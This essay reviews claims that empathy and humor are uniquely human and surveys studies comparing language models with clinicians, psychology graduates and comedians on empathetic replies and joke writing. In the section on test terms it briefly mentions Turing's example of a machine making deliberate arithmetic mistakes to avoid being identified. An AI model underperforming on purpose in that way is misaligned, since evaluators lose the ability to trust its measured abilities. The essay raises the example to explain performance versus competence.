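# Why claims of uniquely human abilities keep failing, and what evaluators can learn

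## Which abilities were said to be uniquely human, and what exactly was claimed?

A human-uniqueness claim is a claim that people have some ability that machines lack or cannot acquire. Mathematicians, economists, doctors and public bodies have made such claims since before the first electronic computer, often about empathy, humor, creative work and persuasion. Language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next word, can now be tested on all four abilities, and on many of those tests they have matched or outscored the people they were compared with. Whether such a result refutes a claim depends on what was claimed, and claims that use the phrase "uniquely human" differ considerably.

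### The claims, from 1950 to 2026

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) compiled the best-known early list of things that people said a machine would never do. It appears in the paper that proposed the imitation game, a test in which an interrogator trades typed messages with an unseen machine and an unseen person and tries to tell which is which. The list includes being kind, having a sense of humor, telling right from wrong, enjoying strawberries and cream, making someone fall in love with the machine, and doing "something really new". It does not include persuasion, unless making someone fall in love counts.

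Turing thought people seldom gave reasons for these statements, so he guessed at their reasoning. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, finds them ugly, each limited to one narrow job and useless for a slightly different one, and concludes, mostly without noticing, that all machines must be like this. Turing called this inference scientific induction and thought the sample was far too small. He compared it to the way most English children decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly. He also attributed machines' monotonous behavior to their tiny memories. Until shortly before he wrote, room for even a thousand digits was very rare.

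This was a conjecture. Turing gave no sign of having asked anyone how they reached their view, and a conclusion that rests on a poor sample can still be true. But later writers did sometimes reason this way in print. *Which careers are most likely to be automated?* (2015), a guide from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, argues from the fact that no machine had yet passed Turing's test to the forecast that machines were unlikely to replace negotiators and persuaders soon.

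The job rankings in that guide came from two Oxford researchers, Frey and Osborne (2013), who estimated in *The Future of Employment* how much of US employment computers could take over. They named three "engineering bottlenecks", kinds of work that would hold automation back: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. To measure these, they used nine ratings from O*NET, a database for the US Labor Department that describes what each occupation demands. The ratings included originality, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others, which covers emotional support as well as medical attention. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they then labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, trained a statistical classifier to predict the labels from the nine ratings, and used it to score all 702 occupations in their data. This procedure produced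 their widely repeated figure of 47% of US jobs at risk.

The classifier reproduced the hand labels well. Given one job from each group, it would rank the automatable one higher about nine times in ten. But Frey and Osborne had chosen the ratings and assigned the labels themselves, drawing on the technical literature and a workshop at Oxford. Their study therefore began with the assumption that a need for persuasion protects a job, and they did not test how persuasive or original a machine could be.

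The forecast was also narrower than its reputation suggests. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne called it unlikely that computers would take over jobs heavy in these tasks "over the next decade or two", or until 2033 at the latest. They wrote that machine creativity was possible in principle, and that making a subtle joke would require a store of knowledge as rich as a person's and some way of grading the subtlety. They thought the main obstacle was that programmers would have to state human creative values clearly enough to encode them, and people disagree about those values.

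Ten years later Frey and Osborne, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, recalled that they had "firmly believed" creative and social work would stay safe from automation, barring major leaps. They now judged that their requirements for a machine to make jokes had been met, since language models had the data and training on human feedback supplied the grading. However, they described the data requirement as a large database of jokes, which is easier to meet than the original requirement of knowledge comparable to a human's. They still saw limits. They now said the obstacle to automating social work was meeting in person, because language models have no bodies, and that ChatGPT could write a sitcom scene "without a deep understanding of humour". A skeptic might see here the AI effect, the habit of redefining an ability to exclude whatever machines have just learned.

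The Oxford Martin School's *Jobs will be automated, but not because of the latest Generative AI* restates the old premise in different terms. It says computers might eventually do most tasks, but people would keep the comparative advantage in creativity and complex social interaction. In the economist's sense of the term, people could have a comparative advantage in persuasion even if a machine persuaded better than any person, as long as the machine's lead in other work was larger.

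In medicine, Health Education England's *Topol Review* (2019) used firmer wording. The UK health secretary had asked the US physician Eric Topol how genomics, digital medicine, AI and robotics would change the work of health service staff over two decades. In the chapter on training, Topol's board called for a focus on human skills that it said computers and AI "cannot achieve", among them empathy, compassion, leadership, reflection and working with others. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) instead quotes the board as concluding that AI "cannot replicate" empathy and compassion. The difference matters a little, because replicating empathy could mean only producing a convincing copy of it. Elsewhere in the review, the board granted that AI can mimic human behavior, "including emotional responses", and worried that patients might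 find this deceptive.

Others made similar claims that year. Brice (2019), in *Technology and humanity in healthcare*, welcomed the review on behalf of the PHG Foundation, a UK health policy think tank, and referred to clinicians' skills "that cannot be automated". The World Economic Forum's *The AI doctor won't see you now* (2019) called compassionate end-of-life care by algorithms "almost impossible to imagine". Taken literally, this is a claim about what people can imagine rather than what algorithms can do.

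By June 2026 the list had hardly changed. *The skills people still perform better than AI, according to workplace experts* (2026), an Associated Press article by Cathy Bussewitz that ABC News published, included empathy, building relationships and resolving conflicts among the skills in which people still have an edge. The people she interviewed gave different reasons. Colleen Adler, an analyst at the consulting firm Gartner, said that AI's tone "does not yet mimic human connection", but that this could change. Marco Iansiti of Harvard Business School remembered a nurse who had looked after him in hospital, and said he would not have let a robot do the same thing. Better software would meet Adler's objection, but Iansiti might still refuse a robot's care.

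### Four claims in one phrase

Adler and Iansiti could both be right, or only one of them could, because they are not making the same claim. The phrase "uniquely human" covers at least four:

- No machine does this now.
- No machine ever could.
- No machine does it with feeling or understanding.
- People will always value it more from a person.

As early as 1949, the physicist Douglas Hartree distinguished what machines could not yet do from what they could never do. Ada Lovelace had written in 1842 that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything". Hartree took this as a remark about the machines "constructed or projected at the time" and left open whether a machine that thinks for itself was possible in principle. Turing agreed with him. Few later writers have made the distinction as carefully. A contributor to the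 trade magazine Physicians Practice (2025) wrote that an algorithm "at this time" cannot replace a doctor who holds a patient's hand, then said that diagnosis takes creativity that algorithms "cannot replicate", without limiting that second claim to the present.

The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson made the classic claim about feeling in a 1949 lecture. He said a machine would equal a brain only when it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and he dismissed signalling emotion as "an easy contrivance". Turing suspected that many statements about what machines cannot do are disguised versions of Jefferson's claim. He had noticed that when someone describes a method by which a machine could do the thing in question, the other person is unimpressed, because any mechanical method seems "rather base". *The AI will see you now*, a review in The Economist of a book by Topol,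 makes the claim openly. The reviewer wrote that a machine could never truly develop the shared humanity that helps patients heal, and added that this "doesn't mean it cannot be faked".

Topol's board wrote "cannot achieve" in a document that plans twenty years ahead, so the phrase is unlikely to refer only to the software of 2019. Still, the sentence can be true in one sense and false in another, and different evidence bears on each.

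As a statement about present machines, the claim needs to specify a date and a task. It can be tested by having people rate replies to the same patients from clinicians and from a good current system, without knowing which is which. The voice assistants of 2019 would probably have scored lower than the clinicians. Howcroft and colleagues pooled comparisons from 2023 and 2024, in which raters on average found the chatbots more empathetic, so for written replies the claim was out of date within about five years. Those studies did not test empathy at the bedside.

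The board's claim about empathy covers every possible machine, so one clear counterexample would disprove it. Establishing it would take an argument that something about computers rules out empathy, not just a series of failures. The board gave no such argument in the passage, only a citation.

If the board was talking about feeling, the ratings hardly bear on its claim, because the raters saw only the replies. Understanding is easier to test. Turing suggested an oral examination in which someone asks a sonnet-writing machine why it chose "a summer's day" over "a spring day", then keeps questioning it to see whether its answers hold up. In a consultation, the equivalent test is whether the next reply takes account of what the patient has just let slip. No such examination settles what the machine feels, if it feels anything. That would require inspecting the machine's workings in light of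 a theory of which physical systems have feelings, and researchers have not agreed on one.

If the claim was that patients value care more when it comes from a person, a comparison that hides the source can't test it. Better evidence comes from showing people the same words under different labels, or from seeing whether patients still choose a person when that has a drawback, such as a longer wait. Here too, the evidence can't show that the claim will always hold, since a survey records only the preferences of its own year. Still, much of the board's practical advice depends on this version of the claim. Health Education England wanted software to take over paperwork so that staff could spend the time with patients, which is sensible if patients want that, even if a chatbot writes well.

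### Terms for reading the tests

Empathy is a construct, an ability that testers try to measure indirectly, through a score. Construct validity is the degree to which the score reflects the construct. In 14 of the 15 studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, the researchers measured empathy with an unvalidated method, most often a single question with a scale from 1 to 5. One such question was "How empathetic or friendly is the response?" A cheerful reply that missed the patient's worry could score well on it.

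A test score can reflect something quite different from the ability the test is meant to measure. Frey and Osborne describe a chatbot called Eugene Goostman that convinced a third of its judges that it was human by posing as a boy from Odessa with poor English. Its score reflected the judges' willingness to excuse a foreign child's mistakes more than its ability to hold a conversation.

Performance is what a system does on a given test, and competence is what it can do under suitable conditions. In an early example from Turing, a machine playing the imitation game would make deliberate arithmetic mistakes to avoid being identified as a machine, so anyone who marked its sums would underestimate its ability. When a language model performs below its competence, the cause is usually simpler, such as a poor prompt or a missing tool. Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools, further training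 and repeated attempts to bring out the best a model can do.

People also fall short of their competence, which matters for the human baseline, the scores of the people testers compare a model with. In the studies that Howcroft and colleagues collected, these people included surgeons, specialist physicians, reception nurses and patient relations officers. Four of the studies took their material from Reddit, an online forum where strangers answer health questions for free. A doctor typing an answer there may not show the bedside manner they would show a patient in the room. A finding that a model is "more empathetic than doctors" therefore applies only to the doctors and messages in that comparison.

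Blind rating means judging a piece of work without being told whether a person or a model made it. This keeps the raters' opinion of machines out of the score, though they can still guess from the work's length or polish. Raters were blind in 14 of the 15 studies, and the write-up of the other did not mention blinding.

Studies use different scales, so to combine them researchers convert each result into a standardized mean difference, usually written $d$. It is the gap between the two group averages, divided by the typical spread of scores within a group:

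$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{model}} - \bar{x}_{\text{human}}}{s}$$

A $d$ of 1 means that the average model item sits one standard deviation above the average human item. Most readers have no feel for that, and there is a more telling form: the chance that a model item picked at random scores higher than a human item picked at random. Suppose that both sets of scores follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution with the same spread $s$. The difference between one random model score and one random human score is then also normal. Its average is $d \times s$, and its spread is $s\sqrt{2}$, because the variances of two independent scores add. The chance that the difference comes out above zero is

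$$P(\text{model} > \text{human}) = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, which gives the share of a standard bell curve lying below a given point. A $d$ of 0 gives 50%, a coin toss. A $d$ of 0.2 gives 56%, 0.5 gives 64%, and even a $d$ of 2 leaves the human item winning about 8% of the time.

Howcroft and colleagues found a pooled difference of 0.87 in favor of the chatbots, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.20. Dividing 0.87 by the square root of 2 gives 0.615, and $\Phi(0.615)$ is about 0.73, so a random chatbot reply would beat a random clinician's reply roughly 73 times in 100. The ends of the interval correspond to 65 and 80. These figures are approximate because ratings from 1 to 5 are not normally distributed and produce many ties, which the formula doesn't account for. By the usual measure, 97% of the variation between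 the studies' results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the 73% is an average over quite dissimilar comparisons and a poor guide to any one of them.

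## Do people find AI replies more empathetic than human ones?

People usually find AI replies more empathetic than human ones when they judge single written replies. Researchers have tested this many times. Most studies take a message from someone who is ill, worried or upset, get one reply from a person and another from a language model, and have raters score both without knowing who wrote them. This design is inexpensive and gives the person and the model the same task. But the exchange ends after one reply, so the studies don't show how the person who sent the message would have responded.

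### Doctors on Reddit against ChatGPT

The first well-known case is *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023). The researchers randomly selected 195 questions from AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers with verified medical credentials answer strangers. The exchanges took place in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release, so the physicians could not have used it. That December, the researchers entered each question into a new session of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Three clinicians from a panel of five read each question with both replies in random order and rated "the empathy or bedside manner provided" from 1 to 5.

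A reply counted as empathetic if its three scores averaged 4 or more. By that standard, 88 of the chatbot's replies (45.1%) were empathetic, compared with nine of the physicians' (4.6%). The clinicians also preferred the chatbot's reply overall in 78.6% of their evaluations.

One of the questions came from someone who had splashed bleach in an eye and feared going blind. The physician thought the person would be fine, told them to flush the eye and gave the number for poison control. The chatbot opened with sympathy, explained how to rinse the eye for 15 minutes, listed the symptoms that needed a doctor and added that blindness was unlikely. The chatbot's answer scored 4.67 for empathy and the physician's 2.33. The physician's answer was short, as one might expect from an unpaid volunteer, but not unkind. Physicians' answers averaged 52 words and the chatbot's 211.

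Length explains some of the preference. When Ayers and colleagues kept only the physician replies above the median length, the clinicians' preference for the chatbot fell to 71.4%. It fell to 62.0% when they kept only the longest quarter. Longer physician replies scored higher for empathy, but still well below the chatbot's replies.

The five clinicians were also coauthors of the paper, and no patients took part. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) addressed the first problem and partly the second. Each of 1,454 US adults recruited online read one of 65 of the original questions, imagined having asked it, and rated one reply. The chatbot's replies still scored higher, whoever the readers believed had written them, though the same words scored lower under an AI label. The chatbot's lead was 0.65 points on the five-point scale, down from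 1.5 in the original study. Ruben and colleagues report this lead as a $d$ of 0.56, calculated by dividing it by the spread of the paired differences. Dividing by the ordinary spread of scores gives about 0.83, compared with 1.91 for the original clinicians' ratings.

They also left out exchanges in which the reply asked for more information, because a question implies that the conversation continued. This is reasonable for a test of finished answers, but it excludes replies in which a doctor showed interest by asking questions.

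### What the pooled results hide

Thirteen of the 15 studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed favored the chatbots, but the pooled lead of 0.87, or a 73% chance of outscoring a clinician, hides large differences between them. In this selection, the last column applies the same conversion to each study's result:

| Who wrote the human replies | Model | Difference ($d$) | Chance that the AI reply scores higher |
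|---|---|---|---|
| Patient relations officers answering complaints | GPT-4 | 2.08 | 93% |
| Physicians on Reddit (Ayers and colleagues) | GPT-3.5 | 1.91 | 91% |
| Reception nurses at a hospital | GPT-3.5, with a person checking its replies | 0.79 | 71% |
| Internal medicine staff answering their own patients | GPT-4 | 0.48 | 63% |
| Neurologists | GPT-3.5 | 0.15 | 54% |
| Dermatologists answering their own patients | GPT-3.5 | −0.99 | 24% |

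Only the neurology study used a validated empathy scale, a ten-item questionnaire called CARE. AI's lead in that study was 1.38 points on a scale from 10 to 50, nearly the smallest in the set. The effect may be smaller when empathy is measured more carefully, but the result could also be due to chance, since the study used only four patient emails.

Knowing the patient may help clinicians write replies that seem more empathetic. In the two studies where clinicians wrote to their own patients with the records at hand, the staff in one trailed the AI by less than average, and the dermatologists in the other scored higher than it did. However, the dermatologists were compared with GPT-3.5, and in studies of that model the AI's pooled lead was only 0.51, with an interval that included zero. The lead for GPT-4 was 1.03, though the difference between the two models could also be due to chance.

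The other study that favored doctors was also in dermatology, but its researchers counted phrases instead of collecting ratings. They tested Med-PaLM 2, a model for medical questions, without prompting it to be empathetic. Its replies contained less empathetic language in total than the dermatologists' replies, but they expressed compassion more often.

Howcroft and colleagues judged six of the 15 studies to be at serious risk of bias. Four of these were the Reddit studies, and in the other two a person could block the model's unsafe replies before anyone else saw them. None of the 15 studies had the patient who asked the question rate the answer. The raters were clinicians, students, laypeople or other patients, and earlier research suggests that patients and clinicians judge empathy differently.

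A second medical review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026), reports a pooled difference of 1.02 from only four studies. It draws on some of the same experiments, including the one by Ayers and colleagues, so it provides only weak independent confirmation.

Psychology studies also favor AI replies, but with a smaller effect. *A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses* (Ong et al., 2026) pooled 19 effects. All 19 favored AI, with a pooled Hedges' $g$ of 0.54, according to *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan et al., 2026), whose team includes Ong. Hedges' $g$ is $d$ with a small correction for sample size, so 0.54 means that the AI reply is rated higher about 65% of the time. That consistency is impressive, but it can't rule out a weakness that the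 studies share, such as judging one reply in isolation.

Another weakness these studies share is that raters may recognize AI replies even when they aren't told the source. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared physicians' and a chatbot's advice about medicines, and its three evaluators recognized the chatbot's replies in 209 of 210 cases. If raters in other studies could do the same, the scores could understate the chatbots' lead on wording alone because raters marked AI down for being AI, or overstate it because they were impressed by AI.

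Most of these results concern models from 2023 and 2024. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* compares newer models, again with physicians on Reddit. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both scored higher than the physicians on empathy, and Gemini scored higher than GPT-5.

### How models do it

Gueorguieva and colleagues compared the wording and ratings of AI and human replies to 101 Reddit posts by people looking for support. They generated 303 replies with GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and paid 27 people with degrees in psychology or a related field to write 290 more. The people were asked to write as a close friend would and encouraged to be as empathetic as they could. Raters who did not know who had written each reply still scored the models higher, with averages between 4.14 and 4.20 out of 5, against 3.71 for the people. Length does not explain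 this gap, because the people averaged 234 words, the same as GPT-4 Turbo and more than Llama (147) or Qwen (166).

The researchers then sorted the language of empathy into ten tactics. The letters are the ones that appear in their template:

| Tactic | What the writer does |
|---|---|
| Emotional expression (X) | Voices a personal reaction to the story |
| Empowerment (E) | Praises the person's character or ability to cope |
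| Validation (V) | Treats the person's feelings as normal or justified |
| Information (I) | Gives facts or points to a source of help |
| Paraphrasing (P) | Restates the person's situation or feelings |
| Reappraisal (R) | Suggests another way to see the situation |
| Advice (A) | Suggests something to do |
| Self-disclosure | Shares a similar experience |
| Assistance | Offers to help personally |
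| Questioning | Asks about the person's feelings or situation |

Human coders marked which phrase in each reply served which tactic. This turned every reply into a string of letters, and the researchers looked for an order that many strings shared. They arrived at this template:

`X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+`

Square brackets mean any of the letters inside, a plus sign means one or more in a row, and a question mark means the item is optional. A reply may open with an expression of emotion. It must then paraphrase, validate or both, one or more times and in any order. After another optional expression of emotion or praise, it alternates between practical blocks (advice, information or paraphrase) and warmer blocks (validation, emotion, praise or reappraisal). A shorter reply also counts if it stops at the end of the first practical block or any later block.

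Suppose someone writes that the dog they had for twelve years died last week, and that people at work keep saying it was only a dog. An invented reply in the models' style might run:

> I'm so sorry (X). You had her for twelve years, and your colleagues are acting as if it were nothing (P). Anyone would be hurting (V). You could try writing down a few favorite memories (A). Some animal charities run grief helplines (I). You gave her a wonderful life (E). You could ask a friend to come over this weekend (A). Missing her this much shows how good those years were (R). For now, it may help to take it one day at a time (A).

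The string is XPVAIEARA. X fills the optional opening and PV fills the first block. The reply skips the next optional slot. AI, E, A, R and A fill the remaining five blocks in order, so the template covers the whole string.

A friend might instead write, "Oh no, not Biscuit. We lost ours in March and I cried in the car for a week. What was she like?" After the burst of emotion, the template's second step requires paraphrase or validation, but the friend shares their own experience and asks a question, neither of which the template includes.

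The template fitted 83 to 90% of each model's replies and 40% of the replies from people with psychology training. Because the researchers had built it from those same replies, they then tested it on replies to 1,000 new posts, using newer versions of the three models. It fitted 60 to 83% of the model replies and only 6.4% of the human ones, which this time were the most popular Reddit comments of at least 100 words. A language model coded the replies in this second round.

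The models just as consistently leave out questions and self-disclosure. In the first set, only about 1 to 11% of each model's replies contained a question, and none contained self-disclosure. The psychology graduates disclosed something of their own in 17% of replies and the Reddit commenters in 68%. The models' lack of self-disclosure is easy to defend, because a chatbot that claimed to have lost a dog would be lying. Their lack of questions is harder to excuse, although nobody would have answered them in this study design.

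Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that people like the replies because of the template. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly, for instance by rewriting a model's replies to break the order. Ruben and colleagues provide some support. Their coders found more validation, reassurance and collaborative language in ChatGPT's answers than in the physicians', and the physicians came across as far more rushed. Replies with more of these warm features tended to get higher empathy ratings.

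People could write empathetically too, but often don't. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, had 968 people comfort a language model that played someone with a realistic problem, such as a lost job or a relative's cancer. About 22% of their messages included things communication researchers advise against, such as giving unrequested advice or turning the conversation to themselves. People who considered themselves empathetic did no better than others. Of the participants who received feedback from an AI coach, 21.6% improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 2.9% of those who received no feedback. Most human baselines in this literature record what people do without coaching, and brief practice would raise some of them.

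Kumar and colleagues' scoring also gives a reason to doubt the models, because it rewards getting the other person to say more and penalizes unrequested advice. GPT-4 Turbo gave advice in 96% of its replies to the first set of posts and asked questions in 6%. Some of those posters may have wanted advice, but raters who see only one reply may also favor one that seems complete, which could be a fault in a conversation.

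### Does the lead survive a conversation?

*HEART* (2026), a benchmark from the company Hippocratic AI and three US universities, tests replies to an ongoing conversation rather than to a single message. It uses 300 written dialogues between a person in distress and a supporter, each cut off at an emotional moment. Twelve people and 16 models wrote the supporter's next turn in one to three sentences. Blind human raters preferred the model's version in 46.8% of comparisons and the person's in 35.8%, and called the rest ties. Excluding ties, the models won 57% of comparisons, a smaller margin than in the pooled studies of single replies.

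That figure is an average across models that performed very differently. On the benchmark, eight of the 16 models ranked above the best human entry, with GPT-5 first. The other eight ranked below it, including GPT-4o and the newer Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also below the human entry, although it had beaten GPT-5 on empathy at answering medical questions on Reddit, so the order of the models seems to depend heavily on the test. Hippocratic AI's own model, Polaris 4.0, came second, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the ranking.

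In 20 of the dialogues, the person in distress was angry, skeptical or hostile to help. In these, the leading models lost their advantage and only matched the human writers. The models kept reassuring and solving problems, while the human writers more often named the tension or set a boundary. The sample is small, and a language model had written the hostility into the dialogues, but this is the one part of the benchmark where one would expect the usual warm formula to fail.

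In *HEART*, however, each writer adds only one turn to an old transcript, and the distressed person never reacts to it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations and had the recipients rate the support. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then assigned them a partner at random, told them which kind it was, and had them exchange text messages for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Human and AI partners got the same instruction to be supportive and empathetic.

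The analysis included 944 people who shared an experience in the two experiments. Most had asked for an AI, and those who got one rated their partner's empathy 0.72 points higher and their own satisfaction 1.22 points higher than those who got a person. Among people who had asked for a person, those who got an AI reported modestly higher satisfaction but not significantly higher empathy or enjoyment.

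The AI's advantage shrinks among people who did not want an AI, but it doesn't become a human advantage. People who asked for a human and got one reported less emotional support than they had expected. The AI's messages were no colder to people who had wanted a human, at least according to a language model that scored them, so the smaller advantage probably comes from what people bring to the conversation, such as a dislike of being comforted by software. Because everyone knew whether they were talking to an AI or a human, the experiment can't separate the quality of the words from feelings about their source. The human partners were strangers recruited online, so the experiment also doesn't show how an AI compares with a friend or a therapist.

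There is less evidence about repeated conversations, because most of the longer studies don't include a human partner for comparison. In *SENSE-7* (2025), participants talked with the same AI agent at least five times over about four weeks and rated its empathy, but none of them talked with a person. Shi and colleagues, in collaboration with OpenAI, followed 981 ChatGPT users for 28 days and found that daily personal conversations shifted people's preferences toward AI and away from humans. People may have come to prefer AI because it supported them well, or merely out of habit.

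In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or on people's relationships, according to a summary of the trial in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). A reply can be rated highly for empathy without making the reader less lonely.

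The largest gap in the evidence is speech. None of the studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed compared a talking model with a clinician. One turned the model's text into audio for patients, but its raters scored the transcript. The human comparisons in *HEART* and in Shi and colleagues' experiments were all in text. In speech, tone and timing convey much of the feeling. People usually leave about a fifth of a second between turns, whereas the median delay before a first word in *HEART* was 0.7 seconds for GPT-5 and almost 14 seconds for OpenAI's o3. Howcroft and colleagues propose trials in telephone consultations, which make up about a quarter of appointments with British family doctors.

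## Can models write jokes as funny as those people write?

Turing listed a sense of humor among the things people said a machine would never have, and researchers continued to treat it as a mark of humanity. Yan and Pedersen (2017) called humor "an expression of human uniqueness and intelligence" in *Duluth at SemEval-2017 Task 6*, a paper about a program that ranked tweets by how funny they were. Others called humor "AI-complete", meaning that a machine would need full human intelligence to master it. Since then, models have written short jokes that raters found funnier, on average, than those written by ordinary people. In a few small tests, raters and audiences could not clearly separate a machine's jokes from those of professionals.

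The AI-complete claim is easier to refute than it looks. If a program can write good jokes of some kind but is plainly worse than people at other things, jokes of that kind don't require full human intelligence.

### The same 25 jokes

The early evidence seemed to favor the skeptics. For *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) asked ChatGPT for a joke a thousand times in January 2023, using ten wordings and a new conversation each time. Twenty-five jokes, all already in circulation, made up over 90% of the 1,008 it returned, and four of them made up about half. The most frequent, about a scarecrow who won an award for being "outstanding in his field", appeared 140 times.

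When Jentzsch and Kersting named a topic, ChatGPT did write new jokes, but they were weak. In its joke about machine learning, an algorithm crossed the road to reach the other side of the training data set. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT could not yet "confidently create intentionally funny original content", though they pointed out that people mostly retell jokes they have heard.

In *How funny is ChatGPT?*, Gorenz and Schwarz (2024) blamed the prompts. A request for "a joke", with no topic, example or audience, invites a stock answer. On this view, the thousand requests measured ChatGPT's default performance, which may not be the best it can do. The jokes on named topics are better evidence of its ability, but Jentzsch and Kersting selected only a handful as illustrations.

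*Getting Serious about Humor* (2024) found that models struggled to write humor, although they beat crowd workers at editing the humor out of a text. The researchers guessed that learning to predict the next word does not give a model "the creative spark required for joke writing", because it favors probable words and a joke depends on an improbable one. But how probable a word is depends on the text before it, so after fifty satirical headlines, a good predictor should rate an absurd ending to the next one as probable.

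### Ordinary people as the baseline

In October 2023, Gorenz and Schwarz gave ChatGPT 3.5 and 105 US adults the same nine prompts. Three were to invent a funny new meaning for an acronym, such as "C.O.W.", three were to fill in a blank, such as a lesser-known room in the White House, and three were to write an insult, such as an honest verdict on a friend's terrible singing. Another 200 people then rated a random selection of the answers from 0 to 6 without knowing who had written them.

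ChatGPT's jokes averaged 2.63 and the people's 2.20. Both averages fall below the middle of the scale, so the typical joke from either source was not very funny. Of the raters, 69.5% gave ChatGPT's jokes the higher average and 26.5% preferred the people's. Those percentages count a rater with a tiny preference the same as one with a strong preference, so they make the gap sound larger than 0.43 points. The results also varied by task:

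| Task | Human writers whom ChatGPT outscored | Raters who scored ChatGPT higher |
|---|---|---|
| Acronyms | 73% | 58.0% |
| Filling in a blank | 63% | 50.5% |
| Insults | 87% | 73.0% |

The insults surprised Gorenz and Schwarz, since OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to avoid offensive language.

The comparison put ChatGPT at a disadvantage in one way, because all 20 of its answers to each prompt went into the pool, including the weak ones, while each person submitted only one. But the human writers earned $2.58 for nine jokes, and few people would work hard on a joke at that rate.

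The same generation of model did badly at humor in stories. In *A Confederacy of Models* (2023), GPT-3.5 averaged 3.3 for humor, significantly below the human writers, while the best models scored between 6 and 6.5. Each model received only ten humor ratings, so the scores are imprecise, but a gap that large suggests that writing a good one-liner and writing a funny story are different skills.

Wu, Weber and Müller (2025), in *One Does Not Simply Meme Alone*, compared 150 memes (familiar images with new captions) by people working alone, 150 by people who could consult GPT-4o, and 150 that GPT-4o captioned by itself. Ninety-eight online raters gave GPT-4o's own memes the highest average scores for humor and creativity. People who could consult GPT-4o came up with more ideas than people working alone, but their memes were rated no better. GPT-4o's lead came mainly from memes about work. The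 three groups did not differ significantly on memes about food or sports.

People nevertheless made most of the four funniest memes, which can happen when a group with a lower average produces more varied work. Wu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had learned the most popular kinds of humor, whereas people drew on their own experience and culture. That may be right, but four memes are weak evidence. Each meme received only about 11 ratings, and if the three groups had been equally good, the people working alone would still have made at least three of the top four about one time in nine.

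### Professionals as the baseline

In their second study, Gorenz and Schwarz compared ChatGPT 3.5 with *The Onion*, a satirical news site with professional writers. They showed ChatGPT the site's 50 latest local-news headlines and asked for 20 more in the same style. Then 217 students rated a mixture of headlines from ChatGPT and *The Onion*, again without being told the source. *The Onion* averaged 2.49 and ChatGPT 2.37, and again neither average was near the middle of the scale. ChatGPT wrote the highest-rated headline, "Local Man Discovers New Emotion, Still Can't Describe It Properly".

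The difference of 0.12 was not statistically significant, and Gorenz and Schwarz describe the two sets as comparable in quality. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from their test statistic, runs from a 0.04 lead for ChatGPT to a 0.28 lead for *The Onion*, so the data are consistent with either a tie or a modest advantage for the professionals. Among students with a preference, about 106 favored *The Onion* and 80 favored ChatGPT. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance roughly 6% of the time.

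Laughter is a more natural measure of comedy than ratings on a screen, and the developer of a joke-writing program called Witscript, himself a comedy writer, used it to test his program. Witscript feeds a comedy writer's joke formulas to one of OpenAI's GPT models. In the fall of 2024, the program and a longtime writer for a US late-night show wrote jokes on the same eight news topics, with three days to finish. The human writer chose his or her best joke on each topic, and the developer chose Witscript's. A stand-up comedian who did not know which jokes came from the program then performed two sets in North Hollywood, to audiences of 35 and 15. Each set had four jokes from each source. Each joke's score was the area under a graph of the laughter's loudness over time, so louder or longer laughs scored higher.

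In the first set, Witscript's jokes averaged 106 and the professional's 104. In the second, the professional's averaged 99 and Witscript's 66. Neither difference was significant, but significance was almost impossible with so few jokes. There are only 70 ways to split eight ranks evenly between two sides, so at the usual 5% threshold a rank test detects a difference only if every joke from one side beats every joke from the other.

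The test did meet its designers' goal of showing that some of the program's jokes would beat some of the professional's. One of Witscript's jokes got the biggest laugh of either night. The result counts against the idea that such jokes require full human intelligence. It is weaker evidence about what a model can do alone, because a comedy writer had supplied the formulas and picked the jokes.

*The Roast of GPT4o* (Lemmens, Genette and colleagues, 2026) also compared GPT-4o with the comedians on Comedy Central's celebrity roasts, where performers take turns insulting a guest of honor. Participants read and rated snippets without knowing the source, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the model and the comedians. Participants were also poor at guessing which snippets were the model's. The text format probably hurt the comedians more, since they had written their lines to perform.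 Gorenz and Schwarz cite research in which people often found jokes less funny as bare text than with pictures or sound.

Comparing a model with lay people and comparing it with professionals give different answers because they test different things. Most people have little practice at writing jokes to order, so a model that outscores them has beaten amateurs making a casual effort. Professional work reflects selection as well as skill. Someone had judged each *Onion* headline good enough to publish, whereas the students saw all 20 of ChatGPT's. Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026) argue in *Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* that humor research often compares a model's unfiltered output with jokes that an audience or an editor has already vetted.

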